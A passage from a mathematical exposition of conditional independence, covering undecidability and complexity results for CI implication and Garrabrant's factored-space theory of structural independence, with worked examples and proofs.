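The last step starts from three pairwise independent variables, any two of which determine the third. Two fair coins and their XOR are an example. *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (Makowski, 2024) gives a short proof that such variables are always uniform. Take possible values x and y, and let z be the value they determine. Since any two determine the third, P(x,z) = P(x,y,z) = P(y,z). By independence, P(x) P(z) = P(y) P(z), so P(x) = P(y). These conditions therefore force the exact fairness that made the XOR example look like a coincidence.

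Li combines such triples into seven variables. Three of them, A₁, A₂ and A₃, are independent, and the other four must equal A₁ + A₂, A₁ + A₃, A₂ + A₃ and A₁ + A₂ + A₃ in some abelian group, up to renaming of values. A map g becomes the variable A₁ − g(A₂). To express multiplication, let

U₁ = A₁ − g₁(A₂), U₂ = A₂ − g₂(A₃) and U₃ = A₁ − g₃(A₃).

Then U₃ is a function of U₁ and U₂ exactly when g₃ is g₂ followed by g₁. One direction follows from the identity U₁ + g₁(U₂) = A₁ − g₁(g₂(A₃)). Equations between products can thus be written as statements that some variables determine others.

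Such claims are CI statements, since Y is a function of X exactly when Y ⊥ Y | X. The problem is just as hard when only disjoint sets of variables are allowed, because Li (2021), in *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication*, had already shown how to express overlapping statements through disjoint ones.

A matroid assigns a whole-number rank to every subset of a finite set, as dimension does for sets of vectors. *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids* (Kühne and Yashfe, 2022) proves that no algorithm can decide whether some random variables have entropies proportional to a given matroid's ranks. An algorithm for the implication problem could be used to decide this, so the implication problem is also undecidable. The proof uses a reduction from the word problem for finite groups instead of monoids.

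These theorems also rule out any complete infinite list of rules that a program can generate. If a program could list every valid implication, an agent could run it alongside a search for counterexamples, and one of the two would eventually determine whether a given implication is valid. Nor can any computable function of the problem's size bound the number of values per variable that the smallest counterexample to a false implication needs. If one could, the agent could search up to that bound and stop.

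### One graph is easy, two are not

For a single DAG, d-separation answers any conditional independence query in time proportional to the number of arrows. *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (Li, 2024) shows that no algorithm can answer every such query when an agent knows that two DAGs both hold.

Two networks can imply something that neither implies alone. Li gives an example with four variables, which we can read as rainfall W, the level of a river X, the output of a mill Y and the price of bread Z. The first network is the chain W → X → Y → Z. It implies that the price depends on rain and river only through the mill, (W,X) ⊥ Z | Y. The second network implies that the mill's output is independent of both rain and river, (W,X) ⊥ Y, but allows all three to affect the price. By contraction, the two together imply

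(W,X) ⊥ (Y,Z).

So the river level carries no information about the price of bread. Either network alone would allow the two to be dependent, the first through the mill and the second directly.

In this case a third DAG, with the arrows W → X and Y → Z, represents the combined knowledge, but such a DAG doesn't always exist. In the earlier example of four plants at the corners of a square, 2 ⊥ 4 | 1,3 and 1 ⊥ 3 | 2,4. Each statement by itself has a DAG that joins every pair of plants except one, which is 2 and 4 for the first statement and 1 and 3 for the second. Together the statements give the pattern of the square, for which no DAG is a perfect map.

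Li proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of DAGs, whether they jointly imply a given CI statement, even when the statement involves only three single variables. This does not follow directly from the 2022 theorems, because the number of premises they use has no limit, and imposing each premise with its own DAG would take as many DAGs as premises.

To get down to two, Li had to make graphs impose functional dependence. One DAG cannot do it, since mutually independent variables satisfy every DAG. Two DAGs can do it indirectly:

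1. Let U be a group of background variables. The first DAG contains the chain U → Y → X → Z, and the second contains U → Z → Y. So U ⊥ Z | Y and U ⊥ Y | Z.
2. These are the premises of the double Markov property. Y and Z therefore bear on U only through some variable T that each of them determines.
3. The first DAG also gives Y ⊥ Z | X. Since Y and Z both determine T, it follows that T ⊥ T | X, so X determines T as well.
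4. Now take two such chains, with variables Y₁, X₁, Z₁, T₁ and Y₂, X₂, Z₂, T₂. In the second DAG, let X₂ have X₁ as its only parent and no other arrows. Then X₂ ⊥ Y₂ | X₁. Both X₂ and Y₂ determine T₂, so T₂ ⊥ T₂ | X₁, and X₁ determines T₂.
5. In the first DAG, Y₂ and X₁ are related only through U, and X₁ bears on U only through T₁. So X₁ ⊥ Y₂ | T₁. Since X₁ and Y₂ both determine T₂, it must be a function of T₁.

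The dependence holds between T₁ and T₂, which have no nodes of their own. Longer chains with several X's provide enough copies of each T to impose many such dependences at once.

### What this costs an agent that merges models

Emmy may well have more than one graph of the same variables, perhaps one learned from her own observations and one from another agent. If she trusts both, Li's theorem means that no data structure she could compute from the two graphs would answer every question about their joint independences. This applies to DAGs, imsets and any future notation.

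She can still list the statements that each graph implies and apply the semigraphoid rules to the combined list, as earlier researchers had proposed. This is enough for the river and the mill. When it is not enough, she misses an independence but believes nothing false. If she knows only that at least one graph is right, the problem is easy, because a statement is safe exactly when both graphs imply it.

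The theorem concerns independence structure without probabilities. If Emmy also has the joint distribution, she can check any CI statement with the product formula, although the calculation may be very long. The difficulty arises when she hasn't yet estimated the probabilities but wants to know which CI statements must hold, for instance to decide which measurements she can skip. Merging can also go wrong because two graphs may be compatible only if all the variables are independent. Li leaves open whether an algorithm can always detect this.

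One may object that these are worst cases. The graphs in the proof encode computations, and there is no particular reason to expect a model of rivers and mills to do so. Computing probabilities in a single Bayesian network is also NP-hard in general, yet people use such networks all the time. *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (2026) notes that undecidability also requires an unlimited number of variables. For any fixed number of variables, there are only finitely many implications, so a finite table of correct answers exists, even if nobody knows how to fill it in.

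The problem also becomes decidable when the statements are restricted to those that condition on nothing, or to those that involve all the variables. In the second case the semigraphoid axioms are complete. But an agent that reasons about a few variables at a time will need conditional statements that involve only some of the variables.

### When every variable has a limited number of values

An agent's sensors and memory have a finite number of states. If every variable has a known maximum number of values, the implication problem is decidable, because a search for counterexamples only has to cover the maximum size. Makowski shows that the problem is still co-NEXPTIME-hard, even when every variable is binary. This means it is at least as hard as any problem for which a computer can verify a "no" answer in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The best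 known upper bound is EXPSPACE, which allows an exponential amount of memory.

Makowski's proof turns the question of whether tiles can fill a k × k square, given rules about which tiles may be neighbours, into a question about independence. Because the input gives k in binary, adding ten digits makes each side about a thousand times longer, while the list of CI statements grows only polynomially.

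This works only if there is a limit on how many values each variable can take. In the 2021 paper, Li proved that the problem is undecidable if one variable has at most two values and the others can have any finite number. So an agent gains little from knowing how many values its sensors can take if its model also includes hidden variables of unknown size.

### Sound tests that miss some implications

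In practice, an agent can use tests, such as the imset test, that find only valid implications but miss some. For example, the previous section gave a four-variable pattern that no discrete distribution has. The imset test does not find that the independences in this pattern imply A ⊥ B | C,D.

A stronger method adds imaginary copies of variables. Take a distribution over some variables and let L be a subset of them. Write X for the remaining variables together, and add a copy X′ with the joint distribution

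P(l) P(x | l) P(x′ | l).

The copy X′ relates to L exactly as X does, and X ⊥ X′ | L. For example, L could be the weather, and X could be a traveller's choice of transport together with how late she arrives. X′ then describes a second traveller with the same habits who makes her own choice in the same weather.

This construction works for every discrete distribution, so the distribution's independence pattern must extend to a pattern on the larger set of variables. In the extension, L has the same independences with X′ as with X, and X ⊥ X′ | L. Matúš called a structure self-adhesive if it passes this test for every choice of L. If the extended set of statements violates a known rule, no discrete distribution has the original pattern. Known rules for many variables can therefore yield new rules for fewer variables.

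Boege and colleagues applied the idea directly to sets of CI statements, searching with a satisfiability solver. They tested polymatroids, which form a cone whose extreme rays generate all the others by addition. With four variables there are 41 extreme rays, and only six contain no entropy function of an actual distribution. With five variables there are 117,983 (Csirmaz and Csirmaz, 2025, *Information Inequalities for Five Random Variables*). These fall into 1,319 types up to relabelling, and Boege and colleagues found that at most 154 of the types can contain an entropy function. The computation took about 330 seconds on a laptop.

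The number of extreme rays doesn't measure how often an agent would meet an impossible pattern in practice. Csirmaz and Csirmaz report that, for a few rays, nobody yet knows whether they contain an entropy function.

One can also copy the copies, and keep going. *Exploring the entropic region* (Csirmaz, 2025) describes indications that copying still does not capture every constraint on entropy. If copying found every valid CI implication, a program could list them all by carrying out all possible rounds of copying in turn, but the undecidability of CI implication rules this out.

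### Implications that survive small errors

An agent that estimates probabilities from data almost never finds an exact independence. Let the error of X ⊥ Y | Z be the conditional mutual information I(X;Y | Z). If the premises of an inference rule have small errors, does its conclusion also have a small error?

For contraction it is, because

I(X;(Y,Z) | W) = I(X;Y | W) + I(X;Z | Y,W),

and the errors of the premises simply add up. In the cycle rule, the error of each conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' errors. More generally, every implication that the imset test finds survives in this way. If u is the sum of the premises' imsets and k·u minus the conclusion's imset is structural, then the conclusion's error is at most k times the total error of the premises.

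Other valid implications have no such bound. Abo Khamis and colleagues give this one:

C ⊥ D | A, C ⊥ D | B, A ⊥ B and B ⊥ C | D together imply C ⊥ D.

The double Markov property provides a short proof:

1. The second and fourth premises give C ⊥ (B,D) | K, where K is the common information of B and D.
2. K is a function of B, so A ⊥ K. It is also a function of D, so C ⊥ K | A. By contraction, K ⊥ (A,C), and therefore C ⊥ K.
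3. Applying contraction to steps 1 and 2 gives C ⊥ (K,B,D), and so C ⊥ D.

The proof relies on K, which a single rare event can destroy, as happened with the two thermometers. Indeed, no constant multiple of the premises' total error bounds the error of C ⊥ D in every distribution.

The implication does survive in a weaker sense. Suppose that each premise has an error of at most ε bits. A family of inequalities that Matúš proved then gives, for every whole number k from 1 up,

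I(C;D) ≤ (k + 4)ε + I(B;D | C)/k.

If B is binary, the last term is at most 1/k. With ε equal to one millionth of a bit and k = 1,000, the error of the conclusion is at most about 0.002 bits, which is small but 2,000 times ε. To halve this bound, the agent has to make the errors of the premises about four times smaller.

Sometimes even this fails, as it did for Intersection with the near-copies of a coin. As the copies become more accurate, the errors of the premises approach zero but the error of the conclusion approaches one bit. In the 2021 paper, Li also cites inequalities that hold for every distribution with certain exact independences, yet fail by a fixed amount in distributions that come arbitrarily close to having those independences.

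*On the recognition problem for limits of entropy functions* (Yashfe, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a given list of integers, one for each subset of the variables, is a limit of the joint entropies of distributions. It follows that approximate CI implication, which tolerates small errors, is also undecidable.

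## Factored sets and structural independence

DAGs and imsets both describe a fixed list of variables. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, points out that inferring causes from data depends heavily on this list. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for example, may reason correctly from the wrong variables. Garrabrant instead starts with a finite set of possible worlds and treats every way of dividing it into groups as a variable. Many of these variables are functions of one another, and DAGs handle such variables badly. He writes the set of worlds as a product of smaller sets rather than using a graph.

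Garrabrant and colleagues restated the theory in 2024 in the language of random variables. The two vocabularies match as follows.

| Factored sets (2021) | Factored spaces (2024) |
|---|---|
| partition of the set of worlds | variable |
| factor | background variable |
| X is coarser than Y | X is a function of Y |
| common refinement of X and Y | the pair (X,Y) |
| orthogonality | structural independence |

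### Writing a set of worlds as a product

A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each partition always leaves exactly one element in common. Recall the object that bears a 0 or a 1 and is either blue or green. It has four possible worlds, and one factorization of them consists of these two partitions:

- number: {blue 0, green 0} and {blue 1, green 1}
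- colour: {blue 0, blue 1} and {green 0, green 1}

Choosing "1" and "green" leaves only the green 1, and each of the other three choices also leaves a single world. Number and grueness form another factorization, and so do colour and grueness. The only other factorization is the trivial one, a single partition that puts each world in its own part. Number does not form a factorization with a partition that separates the green 1 from the other three worlds, because choosing "0" and "green 1" leaves no world.

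The numbers of parts in the factors multiply to the size of the set, so a set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorization. Other sets can have many. Eight worlds fit into a 2 × 4 grid or a 2 × 2 × 2 cube. There are 40,320 ways to fill either shape, but this counts each factorization 48 times because reordering the rows, columns or axes doesn't change it. That gives 840 factorizations of each kind, or 1,681 in total with the trivial one. For sixteen worlds, Garrabrant counts 181,880,899,201.

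A factored space is a finite set of worlds with one factorization chosen. We can write it as

Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ,

so that each world is a list of n values. The background variable Uᵢ is the value of factor i. Every other variable is a function of the background variables. A distribution factorizes over Ω if the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of its n values, which means that the background variables are independent. If number and colour are independent and nine objects in ten are green, the distribution factorizes over number and colour. It does not factorize over number and grueness, which are then dependent.

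An agent may be unable to tell some worlds apart. A factored space model of its observations consists of a factored space and a function O that assigns an observation to each world. There must be a distribution that factorizes over the space and gives every observation the right probability. Suppose an agent hears only whether the burglar alarm rings, which happens with probability 0.19. One model has two factors, burglary and earthquake, each with probability 0.1, and O is 1 (the alarm rings) if either occurs. Burglary is an unobserved variable because the alarm does not determine it.

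Another model has a single factor that records the alarm itself. Every distribution on a finite set has such a one-factor model, so we learn nothing from the existence of a model, only from which independences it accounts for.

### The history of a variable

The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X. For two coins U₁ and U₂, the history of U₁ is {1} and the history of their XOR is {1, 2}. A constant has an empty history. In *A Theory of Structural Independence*, Mayer (2024) explains that h(X) is called a history because the background variables in it must have "happened" before X has a value. Garrabrant builds a theory of time on this idea.

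Histories are harder to define when we condition on an event C. Let C be the event that the two coins match, which leaves the worlds 00 and 11. Within C, factor 1 alone determines U₁, and so does factor 2 alone. The empty set does not, so there is no single smallest set that determines U₁. Assigning each coin its own factor doesn't work either, because the histories of U₁ and U₂ would then be disjoint, which is supposed to indicate independence, even though the coins are equal.

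A further condition on C solves both problems. Let J be a set of factors, and let C_J be the set of combinations of their values that occur in C. J splits C if

C = C_J × C_rest,

where "rest" stands for the factors outside J. In other words, any values of J that occur in C can occur together with any values of the other factors that occur in C. Picture C as a region in a grid, with the values of J along one side and the values of the rest along the other. J splits C when the region is a full rectangle, after reordering the rows and columns if necessary. Garrabrant and colleagues' own term is that J "disintegrates" C.

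When the coins match, each coin can still be 0 or 1, but the combination 01 is missing. So neither {1} nor {2} splits C, and only the empty set and {1, 2} do.

The history of X given C, written h(X | C), is the smallest set of factors J such that

- J determines X on C, and
- J splits C.

Given that the coins match, each coin therefore has the history {1, 2}.

Mayer justifies the splitting condition probabilistically by showing that J splits C exactly when learning C creates no dependence between J and the other factors. Suppose J and the other factors are independent given C under a factorizing distribution that gives every world positive probability. Then, within C, every possible value of J can occur with every possible value of the other factors, so J splits C. Conversely, if J splits C, then J and the other factors are independent given C under every factorizing distribution.

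A smallest set that meets both conditions always exists. Suppose J and K both meet them, and two worlds ω and ω′ in C agree on the factors that J and K share. A third world, which Garrabrant calls a chimera, has the values of ω on J and the values of ω′ everywhere else. The chimera lies in C because J splits C. It agrees with ω on J, so X has the same value in both. It also agrees with ω′ on all of K, so X has the same value in those two as well. X is therefore equal in ω and ω′, so the shared factors alone determine X on C. A similar swap shows that they also split C. The intersection of all the sets that meet both conditions therefore meets them too, and this intersection is the history. For the matching coins, the argument would fail with J = {1} and K = {2}, because the chimera of 00 and 11 is 01, which is not in C.

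One can find the history h(X | C) in two steps. The first is to divide the factors into blocks, which are the smallest nonempty sets of factors that split the event C. Garrabrant proves that each factor belongs to exactly one block. The second is to include a block in the history if changing its factors' values can change X while all other factors stay fixed and the outcome stays inside C.

### Histories that depend on what the agent observes

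A history can depend on which value an agent observes. Suppose the alarm, A, rings exactly when there is both a burglary and an earthquake, so A is the AND of two independent binary factors.

If the alarm rings, the only possible world is 11. Any set of factors splits a single world, and burglary and earthquake both have fixed values, so both histories are empty. If the alarm is silent, the possible worlds are 00, 01 and 10. Each factor can still take both values, but the combination 11 is missing, so the two factors form one block, and burglary and earthquake both have the history {1, 2}.

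The probabilities are consistent with this. If a burglary and an earthquake each have probability 0.1, the probability of a burglary given a silent alarm is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.09. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability of a burglary drops to zero, because both causes together would have set off the alarm.

The original alarm rings for either cause, so the results for ringing and silence are reversed. If the alarm is silent, both causes are fixed and the histories are empty. If it rings, the remaining outcomes are 01, 10 and 11, which form one block. The two alarms have the same DAG and imset, but their histories differ because a history depends on the function that determines the alarm.

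### Structural independence

X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value z of Z,

h(X | z) ∩ h(Y | z) = ∅.

Burglary and earthquake are structurally independent with nothing given, because their histories, {1} and {2}, do not overlap. They are not structurally independent given either alarm, because each alarm has one value that, when conditioned on, puts both factors into both histories. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, ordinary independence is about whether X carries information about Y, while structural independence is about whether the same source of randomness influences both.

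The definition does not use probabilities, so unlike the product formula, it remains informative when z has probability zero. An agent that is certain it will not take some action can therefore still ask which factors would matter if it did.

Structural independence satisfies Composition because the history of a pair is the union of the two histories:

h((Y,Z) | w) = h(Y | w) ∪ h(Z | w).

The history of the pair (Y, Z) given w is the union of h(Y | w) and h(Z | w). It contains both histories because any set of factors that determines the pair and splits the event also does so for each variable. It contains no other factors because the union determines both variables, and the union of two sets that split an event also splits it. So if h(X | w) shares no factor with h(Y | w) or h(Z | w), it shares none with the history of the pair, and Composition holds. The XOR of two fair coins is not a counterexample,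 because although each coin is statistically independent of the XOR, its history, {1} or {2}, overlaps with the XOR's history, {1, 2}, so the premises of Composition are not met.

Intersection fails, as it should. Let X, Y and Z be three copies of one coin, with a single factor labelled 1. Given Z, both X and Y are determined and have empty histories, so X is structurally independent of Y given Z, and likewise of Z given Y. Unconditionally, X and the pair (Y,Z) both have the history {1}, so X is not structurally independent of (Y,Z), as intersection would require.

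Under this definition, a variable X can also be structurally independent of itself given Y. This holds exactly when h(X | y) is empty for every y, which means that Y determines X. Factored spaces can therefore distinguish an exact copy from a noisy one, which imsets cannot do without an extension. If Y is an exact copy of a coin X, the history of X given Y is empty. A noisy copy needs another factor for the error. Learning that Y = 0 then leaves two worlds, one where X = 0 without an error and one where X = 1 with an error. The coin and error factors form one block, so the history of X given Y contains both.

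### The fundamental theorem

The fundamental theorem connects histories with probabilities. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if X ⊥ Y | Z holds in every distribution that factorizes over Ω. d-separation gives the same guarantee for DAGs, but only for variables that are nodes in the graph, whereas in a factored set X, Y and Z can be any functions on Ω.

Soundness is the claim that disjoint histories imply independence. The proof has four steps:

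1. Fix a value z, and let C be the set of worlds where Z = z. Let J be the history of X given z, and let K be the set of all the other factors. Then C = C_J × C_K.
2. Within C, the factors in J determine X. The worlds of C with X = x therefore form a rectangle a × C_K, where a is some part of C_J.
3. The histories are disjoint, so the history of Y lies inside K. The worlds of C with Y = y form a rectangle C_J × b, where b is some part of C_K. The worlds where X = x and Y = y both hold form the rectangle a × b.
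4. In a factorizing distribution, the probability of a rectangle is the product of the probabilities of its sides. Therefore

P(x,z) P(y,z) = P(a) P(C_K) P(C_J) P(b) = P(x,y,z) P(z).

This is the product formula for X ⊥ Y | Z.

Completeness, the converse, is harder to prove. To prove it, Garrabrant represents each event as a polynomial. For two coins, let p₀ and p₁ stand for the values of one coin and q₀ and q₁ for the values of the other. Each world is then a product such as p₀q₁, and each event is the sum of the products for its worlds.

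| Event | Polynomial | Factored form |
|---|---|---|
| All four worlds | p₀q₀ + p₀q₁ + p₁q₀ + p₁q₁ | (p₀ + p₁)(q₀ + q₁) |
| First coin is 0 | p₀q₀ + p₀q₁ | p₀(q₀ + q₁) |
| AND is 0 | p₀q₀ + p₀q₁ + p₁q₀ | does not factor |
| Coins match | p₀q₀ + p₁q₁ | does not factor |

An event's polynomial breaks up in the same way as the event does, with one irreducible polynomial for each block.

Now suppose that X ⊥ Y | Z holds in every factorizing distribution. Any positive values of the unknowns give such a distribution after rescaling, so the product formula holds for all positive values. The two sides must then be the same polynomial:

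Q(x,z) Q(y,z) = Q(x,y,z) Q(z),

where Q stands for the polynomial of an event. Take the irreducible polynomial of one block of the event Z = z. It divides the right side, so it divides the left side too. Since polynomials factor in only one way, it must divide Q(x,z) for every x or Q(y,z) for every y. Otherwise, we could pick an x and a y for which it divided neither, and it would not divide their product. If it divides Q(x,z) for every x, then fixing the value of X never restricts the values of that block, so the block is not in the history of X. The same reasoning applies to Y. No block can therefore be in both histories.

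Garrabrant and colleagues give a later proof, developed by Mayer, based on changing the probabilities of a single factor. A factor is relevant to an event given z if changing the factor's probabilities can change the event's probability given z. For example, doubling the probability of a burglary to 0.2 lowers the probability of an earthquake given a ringing alarm from 0.53 to 0.36, so burglary is relevant to the earthquake given the alarm.

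Suppose that P and P′ differ in one factor only, and let R be their average. R also factorizes. If x and y are independent given z under both P and P′, then

R(x,y | z) − R(x | z) R(y | z) = w(1 − w) [P(x | z) − P′(x | z)] [P(y | z) − P′(y | z)],

where w is a weight strictly between 0 and 1. Independence under R makes the left side zero, so the change from P to P′ cannot affect both x and y. An argument about polynomials then shows that no factor can be relevant to both, even through different changes. The most technical part of the proof shows that a history consists of exactly the relevant factors, and completeness follows.

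The theorem also shows that structural independence obeys every CI implication that holds in all discrete distributions. If the premises of such an implication hold structurally, they hold in every factorizing distribution, so the conclusion does too and is therefore structural. These implications include the four semigraphoid rules and all the cycle rules of the previous section.

### Why a small region of distributions is enough

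The independence X ⊥ Y | Z is structural if it holds for some factorizing distribution P and for all factorizing distributions sufficiently close to P, so there is no need to check every factorizing distribution.

To prove this, take any other factorizing distribution P′ and move the probabilities of each factor in a straight line from their values in P (λ = 0) to their values in P′ (λ = 1). The difference between the two sides of the product formula is a polynomial in λ of degree at most twice the number of factors. It is zero for all small λ, because those distributions are close to P. A polynomial with infinitely many roots is zero everywhere, so the product formula also holds at P′.

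The XOR of two coins shows how an independence can fail this test. Let the coins come up 1 with probabilities p and q. The gap between the probability that the first coin and the XOR are both 1 and the product of their separate probabilities is

p(1 − p)(1 − 2q).

It vanishes when q = 1/2, but the distributions with q = 1/2 form a line in the square of possible values of p and q, so they contain no two-dimensional region.

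As with the tables of a DAG, choosing the factors' probabilities at random from a smooth distribution avoids all coincidental independences with probability one, so the independences among all the variables on Ω are exactly the structural ones. Every pattern of structural independence is therefore the pattern of some distribution, which is not true of imsets.

This is less helpful for an agent that has only data, because data can show that a dependence is small throughout a region but not that it is exactly zero there. For example, p(1 − p)(1 − 2q) is small whenever q is close to 1/2. The theorem also takes the factored space as given, so an agent with the wrong factors, such as number and grueness, may rely on independences that do not hold.

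### The vector and its mean again

No DAG is a perfect map of a vector X, its mean Y and a noisy reading Z of the mean. We can test factored spaces on the earlier version of this case, which has two coins and noise of +1/4 or −1/4. The space has eight worlds and three factors: the two coins (factors 1 and 2) and the noise (factor 3).

| What is known | History of X | History of Y | History of Z |
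|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Y = 0 or Y = 1 | ∅ | ∅ | {3} |
| Y = 1/2 | {1, 2} | ∅ | {3} |
| Any value of X | ∅ | ∅ | {3} |
| Z = 1/4 or Z = 3/4 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | ∅ |
| Z = −1/4 or Z = 5/4 | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |

If the mean is 1/2, the coins must differ, so they form one block, but the noise remains separate. The histories of X and Z are disjoint for every value of Y, which gives X ⊥ Z | Y. The histories of Y and Z are disjoint for every value of X, which gives Y ⊥ Z | X. Without conditioning, all three histories overlap. X and Y are not structurally independent given Z, because a reading of 1/4 could come from a mean of 0 or 1/2, which puts all three factors in one block. The two structural independences are exactly the independences that hold when the coins and the noise are fair, so the factored space model is a perfect map of X, Y and Z.

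Capital-D D-separation also handles this case, but it misses an independence in a similar one, where W is a noisy reading of the second coin alone. In the factored space, the second coin has an empty history given the mean and the first coin, so it is structurally independent of W.

If Y is instead the larger of the two coins rather than their mean, the result changes. When Y and the first coin are both 1, the second coin has the history {2}, which overlaps with the history of W, so the model correctly shows a dependence. According to Mayer, the two methods differ because D-separation does not use the function that determines a node.

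An agent with this model can also start thinking about the difference between the coins without adding a node or redrawing any arrows. The difference is already a function on Ω, so the model fixes its history and independences. For Emmy, this is a clear advantage over a DAG.

The disadvantage is that she has to store and examine the functions themselves. A function of twenty binary factors can need a table with 1,048,576 entries. Some functions, such as a mean, have much shorter descriptions, but finding the blocks of an event may still require searching a large part of Ω.

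## Which patterns factored spaces can and cannot express

Factored spaces can reproduce the independence pattern of every DAG and every undirected graph, and many patterns that involve derived variables. They cannot reproduce the pattern of two fair coins and their XOR. They can therefore express more patterns than graphs but fewer than imsets. Every pattern they produce is the pattern of some probability distribution, which is not true of imsets.

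### From a DAG to a factored space

Garrabrant and colleagues turn a DAG into a factored space by giving each variable one factor for every combination of values its parents can take. Each factor holds the value the variable takes when its parents have that combination.

Suppose X is whether it rains, Y is whether the street is wet, and an arrow runs from X to Y. X has no parents, so it gets one factor, U₁. Y gets U₂, which determines whether the street is wet if it doesn't rain, and U₃, which determines whether it is wet if it does. These three binary factors give eight worlds.

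| U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The history of X is {1} and the history of Y is {1, 2, 3}, so X and Y are structurally dependent. Y depends only on U₂ given X = 0 and only on U₃ given X = 1.

The construction preserves d-separation for any DAG. Two sets of variables are d-separated by a third exactly when they are structurally independent given it:

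1. In any world, each variable copies exactly one of its factors. The factors are independent, so the probability of a combination of values x₁, …, xₙ is the product of n factor probabilities. This is the DAG's own factorization formula.
2. The factor probabilities are the entries of the Bayesian network's tables, and they can be any numbers. The distributions that the space gives to the variables are therefore exactly those that factorize over the DAG.
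3. d-separation finds the CI statements that hold in all of these distributions. By the fundamental theorem, structural independence finds the same ones.

With binary variables, the number of factors equals the number of free parameters. The burglar alarm with the neighbour's call therefore needs 8 factors, and the earlier network of twenty variables needs at most 160. The number of worlds can be as high as 2¹⁶⁰, but an agent only has to store the factors and the rule for choosing which one to copy.

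The factored space also misses the independences that the DAG misses. The alarm has four factors, which allow it any response to burglary and earthquake, so C ⊥ A | (B,E) is not structural. If the agent knows that the alarm rings exactly when either cause occurs, it can delete these factors and define A as a function of B and E. The history of A given B and E is then empty, so C ⊥ A | (B,E) becomes structural.

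The construction assumes that U₂ and U₃ are independent, which the DAG does not. Nobody can observe both, because it either rains or it doesn't. Merging them into a single factor with four values would leave the pattern of X and Y unchanged, and no data on X and Y could favour either version. The two versions differ only on questions that involve both U₂ and U₃, such as whether the street would have been wet with or without rain. An agent asks questions of this form when it compares the outcomes of its options.

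### Independences for some values only

One factor per combination of parent values is often more than necessary. For the traveller who drives or takes a ferry, six binary factors are enough:

- her action
- the weather
- whether the ferry sails in calm weather
- whether it sails in a storm
- whether she is late if she drives
- whether she is late if the ferry sails

Given that she drives, the history of her lateness contains only the fifth factor, and the history of the weather contains only the second. The model thus represents lateness as independent of the weather when she drives, which the DAG could not do. Given that she takes the ferry, the two histories overlap.

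The fifth factor corresponds to a stage in a staged tree, since calm and stormy drives both copy its value. Any staged tree can be converted using one factor per stage, as long as no path goes through the same stage twice. A repeated stage needs a separate factor for each visit, because a single factor would force the same outcome both times. We can then use histories to find the independences between arbitrary functions of the path, which the tree's colours may not show.

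### Patterns that no DAG matches

The conversion does not work in the other direction. A factored space can be a perfect map of the vector, its mean and a noisy reading of the mean, but no DAG can. Graphs also cannot express that one variable determines another. *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025) notes that A ⊥ A is not even well-formed under the graphoid axioms, although it clearly means that A is constant.

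For three variables, one can check all 22 semigraphoids by hand.

| Structure | Patterns on three variables |
|---|---|
| Discrete distributions, imsets | 22 |
| Factored spaces | 18 |
| DAGs | 11 |
| Undirected graphs | 8 |

Factored spaces add seven patterns to those of DAGs. One is the pattern of three copies of a coin. The pattern of the vector and its mean gives three more, because any of the three variables can be the noisy reading. The last three arise when one variable contains two independent facts. If X and Y are independent coins and Z is the pair (X,Y), then X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Y | Z both hold and no other independence does, whereas a DAG in which X and Y are each joined only to Z implies only one of these.

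Factored spaces cannot express four of the patterns, all of which violate Composition. One comes from the XOR of two fair coins, and the version with one biased coin again counts as three.

Factored spaces can also represent the square of four plants, as well as every other undirected graph. The construction uses one binary factor for each connected set of two or more nodes. Each node's variable lists the values of the factors whose sets contain that node. Conditioning on some nodes fixes the factors in their lists and leaves the rest free. So A and B are structurally dependent given C exactly when some connected set contains nodes from both A and B but none from C, which is the case exactly when a path runs from A to B without passing through C.

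The square's nine connected sets are its four sides, its four groups of three corners and the whole square. Each variable is made up of six factors, so it has 64 possible values, whereas a plant has only two, healthy or infected. The construction matches the independence pattern of the plants but not their probabilities.

Unlike DAGs, factored spaces can always express the pattern that remains after variables are dropped, because the remaining variables are still functions on Ω. The example of two burglar alarms with a hidden power surge therefore needs no new kind of arrow, since the surge stays in the model as an unobserved factor.

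Nobody appears to have characterized the patterns that factored spaces produce on four or more variables. They must satisfy Composition and every CI implication that is valid for discrete distributions, but it seems to be unknown whether these conditions are sufficient. It is also unclear whether an algorithm could decide what follows from a list of structural independences. Li's undecidability proof does not apply here because it starts from three pairwise independent variables, any two of which determine the third. If the independences are structural, Composition makes each variable independent of the other two together. Since those two determine it, it must be constant, so the variables cannot encode a group.

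### Every factored-space pattern is real

Factored spaces never produce an impossible pattern, for much the same reason that most distributions that factorize over a DAG are faithful to it.

If we treat variables that differ only in the names of their values as the same, a finite Ω has finitely many variables and so finitely many CI statements. By the fundamental theorem, each statement that is not structural fails under some factorizing distribution, so it holds only on a set of volume zero in the space of factor probabilities. The union of these finitely many sets also has volume zero. Almost every choice of factor probabilities therefore gives a distribution that satisfies the structural independences and no others.

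An example with two coins shows exactly which biases create coincidental independences. There are four worlds and 15 variables. Suppose both sides of each coin are possible. Two variables that can both vary are independent only if every combination of their values can occur, which requires at least four worlds. Conditioning on anything informative leaves fewer than four, so no coincidence is possible. With nothing conditioned on, both variables must divide the four worlds into two pairs, and only the first coin, the second coin and their XOR do so. The coins are structurally independent, but each coin is independent of the XOR only if the other coin is fair. In the square of possible biases, every coincidence therefore lies on the two lines where one of the coins has a probability of heads of exactly 1/2.

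### The fair coins have no perfect map

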